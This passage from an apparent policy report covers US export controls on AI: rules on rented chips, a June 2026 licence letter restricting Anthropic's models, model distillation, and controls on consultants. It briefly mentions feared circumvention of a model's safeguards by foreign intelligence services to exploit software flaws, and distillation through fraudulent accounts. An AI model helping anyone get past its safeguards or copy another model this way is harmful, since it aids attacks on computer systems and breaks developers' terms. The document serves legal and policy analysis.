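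The 50 per cent figure is the weakest part of BIS's reading. It appears in the 2026 preamble, and an operator could not have known from the older wording, as quoted by Holland & Knight, that 51 per cent was illegal and 49 per cent was legal. BIS's reading is therefore much more convincing for chips bought on a Chinese tenant's instructions than for an operator that filled its data centre first and later found that one Chinese customer had grown to just over half. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable".

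BIS also describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". This is consistent with its claim about the past, because section 744.24 covers customers with small shares of large data centres, whom the older section doesn't cover even on BIS's reading. But a data centre with one large Chinese tenant needs a licence by February to continue, and its application will give BIS the facts from which it could conclude that the chips arrived illegally. Knowingly running such chips can break the EAR. BIS's May 2026 assurance to bona fide operators may protect some of them, but BIS gave it before publishing this reading.

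### Whether BIS needed a new law

Another objection is that BIS may lack the power to issue section 744.24. WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act clearly supports every part of the rule, because BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreigners provide to other foreigners. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers, and Congress, which has yet to pass the bill, described it as expanding BIS's authority.

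BIS could answer that it has always regulated items. The act covers foreigners as well as Americans, and BIS has long made licences depend on end use. When it requires a licence for a workbench bound for a missile factory, it is not generally seen as regulating missile design. On this view, a seller who knows that a data centre will serve a Chinese developer is in the same position as the seller of the workbench. Tan's analysis supports the point for chips that have crossed a border.

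BIS's request to Congress for a law is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agency may want a statute to remove doubt, and because the House bill would also have covered data centres in the United States, which section 744.24 does not. The objection is stronger against the provisions for installed chips. When an operator takes on a Chinese customer, the same machines keep doing the same sort of calculations in the same building, and only the paying customer changes. Calling this a "transfer" comes close to licensing the rental itself. The 90-day deadline comes even closer, because it can apply to an operator that has changed nothing.

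The dispute matters in practice even if no operator goes to court. A new sale of chips gives BIS a clear occasion to require a licence, and sellers have little reason to challenge BIS because they depend on it for other licences. A foreign operator that already has enough chips for several years has less to lose by ignoring the February deadline, and it would be defying the part of the rule where BIS's legal position is weakest.

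### Three ways that remain

A Chinese company's subsidiary can still rent chips in Texas, because nobody has exported them. National Law Review concludes that the rule, as written, does not cover American data centres. Chinese customers could therefore move from Malaysia to the United States, as Tan feared.

A covered company can also still rent below the threshold. It can take 757 H100s in any data centre that has at least 1,514 of them without meeting either test, and it can obtain 7,570 chips by doing the same with ten unconnected operators. Training a single model across those sites would be slow and might make them "linked data centers", though each operator would see only its own part and might not know about the link. Running a finished model is easier to divide, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users. The threshold therefore restricts training more effectively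 than use, although BIS wants to restrict both.

The presumption of knowledge applies when a data centre gives no answer or too little, so a customer can avoid triggering it by lying. A shell company in Singapore with a nominee director can supply complete paperwork, which the seller can file as evidence that it did not know. A false answer may therefore leave the seller at less legal risk than a refusal to answer would. Section 744.24 lets BIS respond by "informing" a company that particular shipments need a licence, which, according to National Law Review, it may do where it sees an unacceptable risk of restricted use. But BIS has to discover the deception first, and it cannot inspect every data centre in Asia.

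### Early estimates and comments

In early estimates, Jefferies forecast that the rule would cause Nvidia heavy losses, while Nvidia itself expected none. If Nvidia is right, the rule will change who rents computing power without greatly reducing Nvidia's sales.

Its effect on China depends on licences. All the large rentals that journalists have reported need a licence, and under case-by-case review BIS could approve many of them, as the Commerce Department did with the H200s. Even then, the government would gain a record it has lacked of which Chinese companies rent advanced chips, where and in what numbers. Compliance costs are harder to estimate because they come mostly from changing contracts and measuring aggregate TPP across a whole customer base, work that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects to be onerous.

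Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Companies may also want to ask BIS to define "significant volume". Comments close on 19 January 2027, which leaves BIS 29 days to correct the rule before operators of existing data centres must have their licences.

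## Does a model developer need a licence to give foreigners access?

A foreign company that cannot buy or rent enough chips to train a strong model can often use one that an American developer has already trained. The developer usually needs no licence to allow this. BIS had long held that running a program on someone else's server was not an export, but for 18 days in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models.

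A developer can supply a model in three ways. It can send a customer the weights as a file, publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and return answers over the internet. A customer who holds the weights can run the model without the developer, alter it and pass it on. A customer who gets only answers depends on the developer, which can record the questions and close the account. As of December 2026, the EAR treat the three forms differently:

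| What the developer supplies | Subject to the EAR? | When the developer needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights, as a file | Yes | When the destination, the recipient or the intended use requires one |
| Weights published for everyone | No | Never, as the rules stand |
| Answers from a model on its own servers | Not under BIS's published advice | When BIS tells the developer so, or when it knowingly supports certain weapons or military-intelligence work |

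Since 19 November 2026 no entry on the Commerce Control List has named model weights, so unpublished weights presumably belong to EAR99, the class for unlisted items. An American developer can send them to a bank in Paris without a licence, but needs one to send them to a company on the Entity List if that company's entry covers everything subject to the EAR.

The treatment of hosted models follows from the advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014, in which BIS classed remote computing as a service. A model's answer might still contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a listed item, and the ordinary rules on technology would then presumably apply to it.

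The November rule on rented chips adds an indirect limit, because it also counts computing power used to provide models to D:5 companies. If an American developer hosts its model in Tokyo and sells access to Chinese-owned firms, the Tokyo data centre could therefore need a licence. It would not need one if the developer served those firms from Texas.

### The exclusion for published material

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The August 2026 text in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives examples, including subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm sent to a journal's reviewers with the intention of publishing it.

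Weights on a public website fall under the exclusion for published material if the terms allow people to share them. They may not qualify if the developer forbids users to redistribute them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that the regulations impose duties only for items and activities that are subject to them. When the exclusion applies, the developer therefore has no duty under the regulations to ask who is downloading the weights, and anyone, including a foreign army, can download them.

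Published software is generally not subject to the EAR, but BIS has made two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine that makes a gun or its frame. BIS can therefore control public material by writing a specific exception, but it has not written one for model weights.

### Category 4E091

The United States has written only one export control specifically for AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it to the Commerce Control List as category 4E091 in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* described it as covering the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

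The category covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations), including those used in later fine-tuning. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them would take about 117 days at full speed to reach the threshold. A group of 758 H100s, the smallest that exceeds the November 2026 limit on rented computing power, would take more than four years. Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at full speed for long.

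Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* lists three exclusions, all connected with open weights:

- Published weights were outside the category, whatever their size.
- A company could take a published model and train it further in private, as long as the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. If the published model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations, the company could have added 3 × 10^25 of its own and kept the result outside the category.
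- A closed model was outside the category if it had taken fewer operations to train than the largest published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed one trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been free of the control.

The last of these meant that the threshold rose with the strongest open model, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out. This made sense, since a control on a closed model achieves little when foreigners can download a comparable one. But the definition of "published" does not depend on the publisher's nationality, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the American control by publishing a large enough model. A developer also had to compare its model with the open ones or ask BIS to classify it.

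BIS required a licence to export covered weights to any country and presumed denial outside a short list of allies. A licence exception let companies headquartered in those allied countries receive the weights if they kept them in facilities that met set security standards and were outside the D:5 countries and Macau, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The control also covered weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips. BIS warned cloud providers that they might be aiding a violation if they helped a company from outside the allied group train a covered model, because the company could easily send the finished weights elsewhere without a licence.

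BIS said in January 2025 that it did not believe any existing model met the definition. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule. Its November 2026 rule repealed the category and the claim over foreign-trained weights, neither of which anyone had ever had to comply with.

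### The letter of 12 June 2026

Between the decision not to enforce 4E091 and the category's repeal, the Commerce Department controlled two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without using it. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

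Three days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company that certain exports now need a licence. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States, because giving them access could be a deemed export. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed the letter.

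The government feared that foreign military-intelligence services could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit software flaws.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. To use it, Commerce has to treat the model as "technology", which the act defines as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item. The EAR's definition uses "required" instead of "necessary". Lutnick's letter did not identify the item for which Fable 5 was necessary. A program that can help write thousands of other programs does not obviously fit a definition designed for blueprints and manuals.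 The EAR's definition does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, long before AI models of this kind existed.

The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays a Reuters report that the letter named China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave this fear some factual basis. But the licence requirement applied equally to other foreign users, such as a nurse in Ottawa, and the firm knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

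Commerce could answer that a licence requirement limited to Russian accounts would miss a Russian officer, who would register under a false name. But buyers of any controlled product can hide who they are, so the same reasoning could extend every rule about a few countries to all countries.

### From shutdown to release

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, Americans included, on the evening it received the letter, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) it called the order a misunderstanding and objected that a narrow weakness should not force the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

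On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. So Commerce first restored access to the model with weaker safeguards, for users it had approved.

The department lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for any export of the models, including a release to foreign staff.

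| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations, with their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still coordinating with the government about which other organisations, American and foreign, should get Mythos 5. It also promised officials earlier access to future models for testing, and it had trained a new safeguard that blocks harmful requests but also blocks harmless ones more often than before. The letter therefore affected how the company releases models even after Commerce had withdrawn it.

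### The Legion lawsuit

No court has decided whether BIS may require a licence for access to a hosted model. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, came closest to getting a ruling. It had built its product on Fable 5, and its developers in Canada lost access to the model on 12 June. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal court in Washington, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

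Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary ban on enforcing it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The company called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying competitors would move ahead while it waited.

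A week later Commerce lifted the order. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The suit therefore produced no judgment that would protect another developer or constrain the government, and BIS could send a similar letter again.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Commerce used its licensing power against Anthropic, but the White House got a similar result from OpenAI by asking. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would first release its next generation of models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold) both report that the government had requested the limit. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step while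 officials worked out a regular procedure under an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government, but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

A request has no legal force, but unlike export law it can cover Americans too. Requiring a licence to give foreigners access would not stop an American criminal from using a model to break into a hospital's computers. Anthropic shut out Americans only because it could not tell which users were foreign. A government worried about what a model can do for any malicious user needs a rule on releasing models. Export controls suit the narrower aim of denying a capability to particular foreign states and companies.

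### Whether access should count as an export

The best argument for licensing access is that a customer can gain much of what a model offers without receiving a chip or the weights. For example, a foreign intelligence service could get a working attack on a bank's software from a hosted model. It would be strange to require a licence for the processors that might one day train such a model while letting anyone abroad use the model without one.

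However, hosted access leaves the supplier with more control than either of the other forms. The developer can refuse a question, watch for patterns of misuse and cut off an account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to defeat its safeguards. A developer can do none of this once a customer holds the weights. These powers help most when misuse takes many sessions, as when a customer needs the model's help over months to design a weapon, and much less when one answer can do the damage, because closing the account afterwards does not take the answer back.

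The legal case for requiring a licence is weaker here than for the November rule on rented chips. When BIS regulates a data centre in Johor, it can point to American chips that have crossed a border, but when a Canadian queries a model in Virginia, only the question and the answer cross one. Mayer Brown notes that when Lutnick signed the letter, BIS's three advisory opinions on remote access were still on its website, and Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over such access.

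### Letters to single companies

BIS can restrict a model quickly with an is-informed letter. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas it gave companies four months to comply with 4E091 and then abandoned that control. BIS can withdraw a letter just as quickly, and it doesn't have to guess in advance which technical threshold will separate a dangerous model from a harmless one.

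The drawback is that other companies cannot tell whether they will get a similar letter. The letter did not describe the concern specifically, and Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of the weakness. The company then tested other models for the reported behaviour and found that many less capable ones, including its own older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. BIS had sent no letter about those. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result, though it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre also judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The quick lifting of the order is equally consistent with Anthropic's account and with the government having obtained the stronger safeguard it wanted.

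A letter to a single company also invites suspicion about the government's motives. Anthropic was already suing the administration, which had moved to blacklist the company as a supplier after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Whether or not the disputes were connected, outsiders had no public standard for checking whether Commerce would have treated another developer the same way.

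Mayer Brown suggests a middle course. The EAR have a holding category, 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS could use it to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer could compare its own models with them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it also wants a statute with a transparent process and rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

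### Checking nationality

A chip exporter has a delivery address and a corporate customer whose owners it can look up. A developer may have little more than an email address, a payment card and an internet connection, none of which proves citizenship. A developer that judged by location would misclassify both a Canadian who lives in Seattle and an American on holiday in Toronto.

When customers are businesses, there are more people to check. Legion was an American company, so a check on the company alone would have passed it, but the order barred its Canadian developers. If the order had stayed in force, Legion would also have had to ask about the nationality of its own customers' staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised both developers and the companies that use their models to consider whether they needed internal controls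 on users' nationality. For a consumer service, a reliable check might mean collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom pose no risk.

A rule about companies would be easier to follow. Anthropic already refuses customers that Chinese companies control, so it has some practice in asking who owns an organisation. If Lutnick had limited the letter to companies with headquarters or a parent in a D:5 country, Anthropic might have been able to keep the models available to nearly everyone else. Chinese buyers could still have used shell companies or individuals' accounts, as they can with rented chips.

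### Foreign weights and protected speech

A letter to an American developer cannot restrict a model that somebody else has published. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If foreigners can get the same help from a model they can download, requiring a licence for the American one mainly drives away its developer's customers. This argument depends on how close open models are to the American ones. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If so, a control on Mythos 5 would deny foreigners help that they could not yet get from a model they can download.

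The published-material exclusion also gives developers an odd incentive to publish. On the reasoning of the June letter, a developer could need a licence to let a foreigner ask its model a question, but none to give the same foreigner the whole model by publishing the weights. Publication is the one form of supply that nobody can reverse. BIS could add an exception to the exclusion for the most capable weights, like those for encryption software and gun files. Opponents would reply that open weights let researchers, small companies and poorer countries use and examine models they could never train, and that an American exception would not stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing.

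Such an exception would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Defense Distributed, an organisation that publishes files for printing guns, brought constitutional claims against the State Department's export controls on those files. The government argued in 2021 that these claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files under the ITAR (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, Western District of Texas, 2023).

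Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. A programmer can read source code and learn from it, but hardly anyone can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. But researchers publish weights to share results, and the court in *Junger* protected code that also made a computer do something. Even if the First Amendment covers weights, a court could uphold a control that was narrow enough and served a strong security interest. The speech argument is probably weakest against a restriction on paid access to a hosted model, which looks more like the regulation of a service.

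### Copying a model through its answers

A foreign firm can also use access to a model to build a rival. It sends the model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The weights never leave the developer's servers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models, and in April 2025 the House select committee on China judged it highly likely. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting answers from Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

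The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are poorly suited to controlling imitation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Those answers are ordinary text, and most would need no licence even if the original model's developer sent them to Beijing. Category 4E091 would not have helped much either, because it applied to weights that took an enormous amount of computing to train, and imitation is attractive because it takes less. For now, developers mostly rely on contract terms that forbid imitation, and on finding and closing the accounts used for it.

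The House version of the Remote Access Security Act could let BIS require a licence for the access itself, which would put the duty on the American developer. Another House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act of 2026, would instead have the government identify foreign firms that extract the abilities of closed American models by training on their answers, and it could then sanction those firms. Anthropic has argued for keeping the chip controls tight as well, since a firm still needs chips to collect and train on answers at scale.

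Punishing the copier spares ordinary foreign customers and requires nobody to prove their nationality. But the evidence is in the logs of the developer, which is accusing a competitor. The developer also has to distinguish a firm that asks a million questions to train a model from one that asks a million to run a call centre. BIS could already put a copier on the Entity List, which would cut off its supply of American chips and software. But BIS's published view is that remote use is a service, so the listing would not by itself stop the firm from opening another account. iFlytek, similarly, could rent restricted chips while on the list.

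## Do the controls reach consultants and engineers?

A foreign company that cannot buy the chips or get access to the model can still hire someone who helped to build it. Governments find this kind of supply the hardest to control, because a person can carry know-how across a border without a customs declaration and still has it after passing it on. Nobody can withdraw know-how once it has been shared, the way a data centre can switch off a rented chip.

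Advice may also involve no controlled item. An engineer who has kept a training run going for months on 10,000 chips has learned which faults matter, which data to discard and when to restart. Little of that is written down, and no entry on the Commerce Control List describes it. Regulators have therefore placed duties on the person who helps or the employer who shares information, or based them on the purpose of the help.

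### The US-person rule

Section 744.6 of the EAR binds "US persons" whether or not they send any goods. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States, such as a French consultant during a week in Boston.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the text of 13 August 2026, forbids US persons without a licence to "support" projects involving chemical or biological weapons anywhere, nuclear weapons or missiles in many countries, or some chemical plants. It also covers support for military-intelligence users and uses in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and countries under near-total embargoes. Support includes any "contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit any of these.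 Read literally, that includes non-technical jobs, such as cooking at a military-intelligence headquarters.

BIS refuses a licence for weapons work if the help would contribute materially, and it presumes denial for military intelligence. The rule does not apply when another department, such as State or Energy, already requires a licence for the same activity.

Section 744.6 covers only a short list of projects, however. An American who advises a Chinese tank brigade or a provincial police force does not break it unless the work involves intelligence or one of the listed weapons, although separate rules on weapons may still apply to her.

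### Americans in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 BIS used the same section to stop US persons from helping China's most advanced chip plants. The section lets BIS send an is-informed letter to one person or company, but this time BIS informed every US person through the Federal Register. BIS's legal ground was that such work "could involve 'support'" for weapons of mass destruction.

The ban concerned items not subject to the EAR, such as a machine made in Japan without American technology. BIS could not require a licence for the machine, but it could require an American to get one before approving the sale, delivering the machine or repairing it.

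The ban took effect on 12 October, five days after BIS released it, and companies reacted before they had worked out its scope. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until further notice. The American chip equipment makers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory chip maker. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who now had to consider whether their jobs were legal.

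Social media posts exaggerated when they claimed that every American in the Chinese industry had resigned overnight, and it is unclear how many left for good. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, stayed in charge of his company. Its annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese national, while earlier reports had listed him as American.

The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the controls a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The ban now applies to US persons who authorise a shipment, deliver it or service the equipment. It leaves out clerical work, such as preparing invoices. It also exempts people who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in certain allied countries, unless a company from a D:5 country or Macau owns most of their employer.

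An American engineer at ASML can repair a machine in a Chinese plant without a personal licence, but an American who does the same repair for a Chinese toolmaker needs one. ASML itself must still follow any Dutch and American rules on the machine. The same freelancer may need a licence for one client and not for another.

Pure advice may fall outside the ban, because BIS excluded activities not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items. An American can probably coach a plant's managers on hiring. But if she gives them an unpublished recipe for etching chips, she is transferring technology, which the EAR count as an item.

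### Foreign staff at home

American employers can also export know-how by sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and it is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing someone a drawing or explaining it aloud can count as a release of the technology. Whoever releases it, usually an employer or a university, is responsible for following the rules. US permanent residents and people with refugee protection do not count as foreign persons.

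If a Californian chip designer employs a British engineer and a Chinese engineer, both on temporary visas, it may need a licence to show the Chinese engineer the plans for an advanced chip, but not to show them to the British engineer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that when BIS widened the chip controls in October 2023, it invited comments on how they should apply to such disclosures, known as deemed exports, so it had evidently not settled the matter.

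The deemed export rule does little to restrict AI know-how, because it controls only what the Commerce Control List or another licence requirement covers. Most methods of training a model are not listed, so a laboratory can generally discuss them with foreign staff. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was an exception. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter expressly included any "deemed export or deemed re-export" of two models.

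The rule also does little to restrict an employee who leaves. He needs a licence, as the exporter, to take controlled documents home to China. But if he takes only his experience, he has no item to declare, and as a Chinese citizen outside the United States he is no longer a US person.

### Defense services and the hackers in the Emirates

The ITAR require Americans to get State Department approval before providing a "defense service". That includes helping foreign persons design, develop, produce, repair or use a "defense article", meaning anything on the United States Munitions List. It also includes giving them controlled technical data and training foreign forces, which covers "military advice". The rule applies inside the United States as well as abroad, so a consultant can provide a defense service without leaving Virginia.

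The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke shows how this works in practice. All three had served in the U.S. military, and Baier and Adams had also worked in intelligence. They joined an American company that provided cyber services to the government of the United Arab Emirates. The company had State Department approval, on terms that forbade targeting Americans and required official consent before it released material on hacking.

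Around the end of 2015 the Emirati government moved the contract to a local competitor, which the U.S. Department of State (2023) names as DarkMatter. DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise, so it hired the American team's managers at higher pay. They kept working in the same building, on the same terminals. Their old employer had warned them, orally and in writing, that they would need their own approval from the State Department, but none of them applied.

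In 2016 DarkMatter paid an American firm about $750,000 for code that could break into a smartphone without its owner touching anything. When it arrived, the code alerted the phone's user and did not collect data by itself. The team removed the alerts, added software to extract messages and passwords, concealed where the attacks came from, and built a graphical interface for the operators called "Karmageddon". According to the agreement, the group's operations gave access to data from thousands of targets around the world.

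The licensing violation was supplying defense services without approval. The Munitions List includes electronic systems "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that collect or analyse signals, and prosecutors treated at least one of the team's systems as one of these. They also brought a charge of conspiring to commit computer and access-device fraud, which would have been a crime even with an export licence.

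The men admitted the facts but did not plead guilty. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. In return, the government agreed to drop the charges after three years if they kept the terms. They had to give up their security clearances and may never seek American ones again. They also promised never to work for the Emirati security services or for firms that supply those services with hacking, and they must forfeit anything they earn if they do. The U.S. Department of State (2022) settled its own charges with them in August 2022 and, according to the news site MeriTalk, barred them from all ITAR activities until 2025.

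Violating the ITAR is a crime only if done wilfully. The government had unusually good evidence of this because the men had received regular training on the rules and repeated legal warnings, but few consultants leave such a clear record. The penalties were also based on what the men had earned, which makes them a weak deterrent for people who think they might not be caught.

### Technical assistance in the EU and the UK

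European law is narrower. Article 8 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821, as adopted in 2021, covers "technical assistance", which includes advice, training, consulting and passing on skills, even by telephone. It binds anyone who provides this help from the EU to a country outside it, and EU residents who provide it abroad or to a visitor from outside the EU.

A provider needs a licence when the authorities inform them that the assistance relates to listed dual-use items that are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported weapons. A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may extend the rule to unlisted items. Public information and basic scientific research are exempt, as is help provided in close partner countries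 such as the United States and Japan.

Two of these conditions weaken the rule for AI. Advice on choosing training data may not relate to any listed item. The regulation also counts only arms embargoes imposed by formal decisions, such as those of the EU's Council or the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, so the rule may not cover help to the Chinese army.

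In the United Kingdom, the Export Control Order 2008 restricts technical assistance if the provider knows, or the government has told them, that it is meant for weapons of mass destruction. The order binds people in the country and British persons abroad. Separate sanctions regulations ban military assistance to particular countries, including Russia.

In October 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence warned that up to 30 former military pilots had gone to train Chinese pilots. The BBC reported that the training broke no British law. Parliament later passed the National Security Act 2023, which makes it an offence to assist a foreign intelligence service in activities concerning the UK. Because the act addresses spying, ordinary teaching for a foreign air force can still fall outside it.

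### Three cases from AI

Suppose an American consultant designs a training run for a foreign army. She chooses the data, works out how many chips the army needs and writes the schedule, but supplies no chips or software. If the model will sort intercepted radio signals for intelligence officers, she probably needs a State Department licence, because the finished system would fit the same Munitions List entry as the hacking tools in the Emirates. This holds for Brazil's army as well as China's, though State's policy is to refuse licences for China.

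The answer is less certain if the model forecasts how many spare tyres the army will need. Commercial forecasting software is unlikely to be a defense article, so the State Department would have to argue that she is giving military advice. BIS could step in only if she knew the work would benefit military intelligence or a listed weapons project.

A US citizen who leaves an engineering job at an American AI laboratory to join a commercial AI developer in Hangzhou ordinarily needs no licence. Training a commercial model is not among the projects in section 744.6, and her skill is not an item under the export rules. Her old employer may sue her if she takes its secrets, but under trade-secret law, not export controls. She would need a licence if she knew that the model was for a military-intelligence user, as BIS warned in its May 2025 statement on AI training.

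A researcher who describes a new training method in a public lecture needs no licence, even with Chinese officers in the audience, because the EAR exclude information released at an open conference.

Small changes in the facts can reverse these answers:

| Change in the facts | American licence needed in December 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant is French and advises from Paris, using no American items | No | She is not a US person, though EU law may apply |
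| The engineer brings unpublished designs for advanced AI chips | Yes | The designs are controlled technology, whoever carries them |
| The engineer's new employer is on the Entity List, but she brings only her skill | Usually no | The list restricts items, and her employment is not one |
| The engineer repairs foreign-made machines for a Chinese company at an advanced chip plant | Yes | The chip-plant ban covers servicing |
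| The engineer is a Chinese citizen who has moved home with only her skill | No | She is no longer a US person |
| The researcher repeats her lecture privately for a Chinese military-intelligence institute | Yes | She performs a service for that institute, even if the content is public |

The last row follows from the wording of section 744.6. BIS exempts published information from the chip-plant ban, but says the ban's exclusions do not limit the general prohibition on supporting weapons projects and military intelligence.

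### The proposals of July 2024

On 29 July 2024 the Biden administration proposed to close several of these gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would extend section 744.6 to military end users, to "military-production activities" and to intelligence services generally. The consultant who forecasts the Chinese army's demand for spare tyres would then need a licence, even if her advice did not count as military.

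A second BIS proposal concerned police and other "foreign-security end users", whom Congress had extended the law to cover in 2022. It would restrict individuals only from supporting organisations that BIS had marked with a special footnote on the Entity List. Civilian ambulance, firefighting and rescue services would be exempt, according to JD Supra's *BIS Publishes Proposed Revisions to EAR*. At the same time, the State Department proposed a new definition of defense services and BIS proposed controls on some facial recognition systems, according to King & Spalding's *The US Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules Expanding Controls*. Americans would not need a BIS licence for services that State had already authorised.

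Marking police organisations would spare individuals some work, because they could look up a name. The military proposal would require more work from them. Sidley's *US Department of Commerce Proposes Expansive New US Person Controls* (2024) points out that Americans would have to judge from the facts whether an unlisted customer was a restricted user, and then whether their own work amounted to support. A freelance engineer would have to do this without the lawyers a large company has, and would face criminal penalties if she deliberately ignored the signs.

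BIS has not adopted the proposals. Comments on the military proposal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) closed on 27 September 2024, and a Federal Register tracker still listed it as a proposed rule in February 2026. The version of section 744.6 in force on 13 August 2026 was last amended in January 2025 and contained none of the proposed additions. BIS announced no new duties for individual advisers in the summary of its November 2026 rule on rented chips.

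### Movement, research and nationality

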